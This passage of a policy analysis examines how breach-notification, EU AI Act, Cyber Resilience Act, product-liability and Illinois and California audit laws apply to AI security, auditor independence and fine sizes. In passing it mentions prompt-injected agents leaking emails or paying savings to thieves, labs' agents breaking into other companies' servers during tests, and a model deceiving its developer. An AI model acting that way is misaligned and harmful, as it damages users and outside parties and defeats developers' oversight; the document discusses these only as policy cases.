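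It is less clear whether companies became more careful. The study could not separate the effect of better security from that of precautions consumers took, and stricter laws were no more effective than weaker ones. The retailer behind TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million records, or less than $4 a record, and its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later. Consumers often did little too. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 people used the free credit monitoring on offer.

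Telang later tested, with Hydari and Liang, whether customers punish a company for a breach (*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, 2024). They studied Home Depot, a home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could easily switch only in the first group, but sales there did not fall relative to the second group's.

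The estimate is imprecise, however. Its margin of error includes a fall of about 16% in sales, or 5% in visits. The data covered only debit cards and about ten weeks after the news, and the comparison would miss customers who stayed away from all the stores equally. Still, Home Depot warned investors of legal and repair costs but not of lost sales, so it seems not to have expected a boycott.

Companies can also save money by not disclosing breaches, so Kansas City Fed (2016), a regional branch of the US central bank, suggested that notification laws may need oversight. A bank's customers can watch their accounts once they are told of a breach, but when thieves copy an AI model's weights, there may be nobody to notify, because no one knows in advance whom the thieves will harm.

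### Security duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, from 2024, also requires protection beforehand. It sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help run power grids. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use. Where appropriate, developers must address threats including data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

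The word "appropriate" sensibly leaves developers room to argue that a defence reduces accuracy too much. But it also leaves unclear how much protection is enough, so technical standards will have to specify this. For most high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them with simulated attacks, reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the computers that hold it, including against theft of the weights. However, the article doesn't specify a required level of protection, such as one of RAND's five security levels.

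The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, covers software and connected devices in general. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Later they will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Defaults helped safetensors spread, so requiring secure defaults could do more than advising users would. The ban on known flaws is harder to apply to an AI agent, because prompt injection is a known flaw that nobody can remove entirely. The law ties this requirement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so much will depend on what regulators accept. A chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside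 the law.

| EU duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most capable general models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | The same, but the lower figure for small firms |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | September 2026 | 2.5% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
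| Cyber Resilience Act, design and updates | December 2027 | The same |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported that the law postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. Companies that had waited to prepare saved money that others had spent early, which gives any firm that expects another postponement a reason to wait again.

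### Who can sue under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member country has to write into its own law, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, but a victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. When one company builds another's defective model into its product, the victim can hold both companies liable.

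Several rules matter particularly for security:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale. It can't do so if the cause was a missing security update that it could have supplied. A user who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less.
- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. It can try to recover the money from the hacker, who has usually disappeared.
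- A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member countries may remove this "state of the art" defence.

The last rule concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it. The seller of an AI agent could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered prompt injection, because developers publish their models' failure rates. The seller would have a better chance arguing that its product wasn't defective, because people aren't entitled to expect an agent to withstand every injection. Courts will have to decide how much resistance people can expect. They may consider how the company presented the product, so confident advertising could increase its risk of having to pay damages.

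Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Some examples show how narrow this is:

| What a defective AI system does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hacked medical system injures a patient | Yes |
| An injected instruction makes an agent destroy someone's family photographs | Yes, for example for the cost of restoring them |
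| The agent sends her private emails to a stranger | No, unless this causes a recognised injury |
| The agent pays her savings to a thief | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| A lab's agents break into another company's servers | No, because companies can't claim |

Most of the harm in the incidents of 2026 would fall into the last row. Victims the directive doesn't cover have to rely on contracts, privacy law or national negligence rules. For victims it does cover, courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A company that ignores the security duties in the other two laws could therefore make it easier for injured people to sue.

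### Audits in Illinois and California

American states have focused on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Legislators removed several testing requirements before passing the bill, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks and protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether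 it has met these duties and followed its own framework.

| State law | What it requires | Starts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety protocols and incident reports | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties and a yearly audit | Audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | State approval for auditors who want it; no company needs an audit | State criteria due by January 2028 | None for going without an audit |
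| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But few incidents qualify. In Illinois, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model normally counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have to be reported unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must separately send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which could reveal some problems earlier.

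In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It covers chipmakers as well as labs, and companies can begin immediately instead of waiting until 2028. But a company can abandon it when the burden grows, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

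Federal politics also make the state laws' future uncertain. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The Illinois law lets a developer follow federal rules instead if they are at least equivalent and include independent audits. A voluntary accord would not meet that condition.

### Does an audit protect a company in court?

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers something close to a safe harbour. If a state-approved organisation had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a legislative record, shows that lawmakers later removed this presumption.

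The signed law gives audited companies no such protection. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim for harm. A company can therefore offer a good audit as evidence of care, but a jury can still find it negligent. A bad audit could help the victim by showing that the company knew about a weakness.

A hypothetical example shows why the presumption was risky. Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing strangers a $50 million loss, and victims who sue win half the time. Extra security costing $300,000 would halve the chance of harm. A certificate costing $100,000 would reduce the victims' chance of winning to 10%.

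| What the developer does | Its expected bill | Victims' expected loss after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Adds the security | $550,000 | $250,000 |
| Buys a certificate that requires the security | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Buys a certificate that requires nothing | $200,000 | $900,000 |

Without certificates, the developer does not add security. A strict certifier can persuade it to, which leaves the victims slightly better off. But if the developer can choose its certifier, it will look for a lax one, and the victims' losses then nearly double. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the original bill would have had certifiers audit their own independence from the industry.

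The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that mentioning audits in the law would pressure companies to buy them as a defence against lawsuits. It wanted the law to prevent victims from using the lack of an audit as proof of negligence. The signed text only partly does this. It creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard, but it doesn't forbid victims from mentioning that a company never had an audit.

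### Can a company comply without being secure?

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a lab kept the promises in its own framework, so a lab can pass without being well protected. A lab that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises strong protection and falls slightly short. Breaking its framework can cost a lab up to $1 million, but to weaken the framework it only has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage cautious promises. Setting a minimum, such as one of RAND's levels, would make the law stronger, though a fixed list of protections would soon go out of date.

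Checklists also show only whether a company has a protection, not how well it works. An auditor learns more by trying to break in than by reading policies. The Illinois law allows such tests but doesn't require them, and it lets developers restrict copying and note-taking to protect their secrets.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on fees. These rules prevent the most direct ways of buying a favorable report, but the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose the next year's contract.

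California also weakened its rules on auditors' employment. A draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while the audit is under way, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also bars auditors with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but that standard is easier to dispute than a fixed period. A stricter ban would have made qualified auditors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for the labs.

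*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a better arrangement. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois already collects fees from large developers to run its law, so it could pay for audits in the same way. AI security is harder to measure than emissions, though, so repeat inspections would be less reliable.

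The Business Software Alliance, which opposes SB 813, fairly criticizes the bill for not requiring auditors to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently tested methods. Auditors short of time may also rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this can create false confidence when the systems share blind spots.

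### The burden on small firms

A €200,000 assessment would cost a firm with €2 million in annual sales 10% of those sales, but a firm with €20 billion only 0.001%. Lawmakers have responded with exemptions for smaller firms. The Cyber Resilience Act spares small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois requires audits only of developers with large revenues.

However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new lab could train a highly capable model before it has many customers, and its weights would be as useful to a thief as a large developer's. In Illinois, the lab would have to publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it would need neither a framework nor an audit, and the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. Public money for audits would ease the cost to small labs while ensuring they are still checked. Minimum standards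 can also make an industry better off as a whole, as Tsoy found, even if some firms would rather not have them.

### When a fine is too small to matter

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when

cost of complying < chance of detection × fine

Suppose a developer has €20 billion in yearly sales and would save €100 million a year by neglecting its duties under Article 55. The AI Act caps the fine at 3% of sales, or €600 million. If the European Commission has a 10% chance each year of discovering and proving the violation, the expected fine is at most €60 million, which is less than the developer saves. For the expected fine to exceed the savings, that chance would have to be above about 17%, or above 83% if the Commission imposed only a fifth of the maximum.

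Fines may not be enough to make a lab adopt the most expensive protection, even if violations are certain to be detected. In the earlier example of two competing labs, one lab gained $3 billion a year by leaving its weights unprotected while its rival secured its own. The lab with unprotected weights had sales of $8 billion, so the largest possible fine would be $240 million.

The Commission's stronger power is to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer in the example makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it €2 billion in sales, more than three times the maximum fine. Regulators may hesitate to use this power, because European customers would lose the product too.

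The Illinois penalties are much smaller. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest developer that must be audited, and 0.015% for one with $20 billion in revenue. But every covered developer must publish its auditor's report, with redactions, so a poor result could drive away customers or raise its insurance premiums. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law, though a state agency can impose smaller penalties for missing or false disclosure statements. Victims can't sue under the law, but they may be able to use a published report as evidence in a negligence case.

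### Enforcement so far

Most of these duties are too new for anyone to have enforced them. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and in early December it was still planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the intrusions during tests. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and the new product liability rules don't cover products that were already on the market.

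California's case against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than SB 53. A prosecutor who wants to act against a lab today may find such general laws more useful than a statute that mainly requires labs to publish documents. Labs would then learn what the law requires from court decisions, which could take years.
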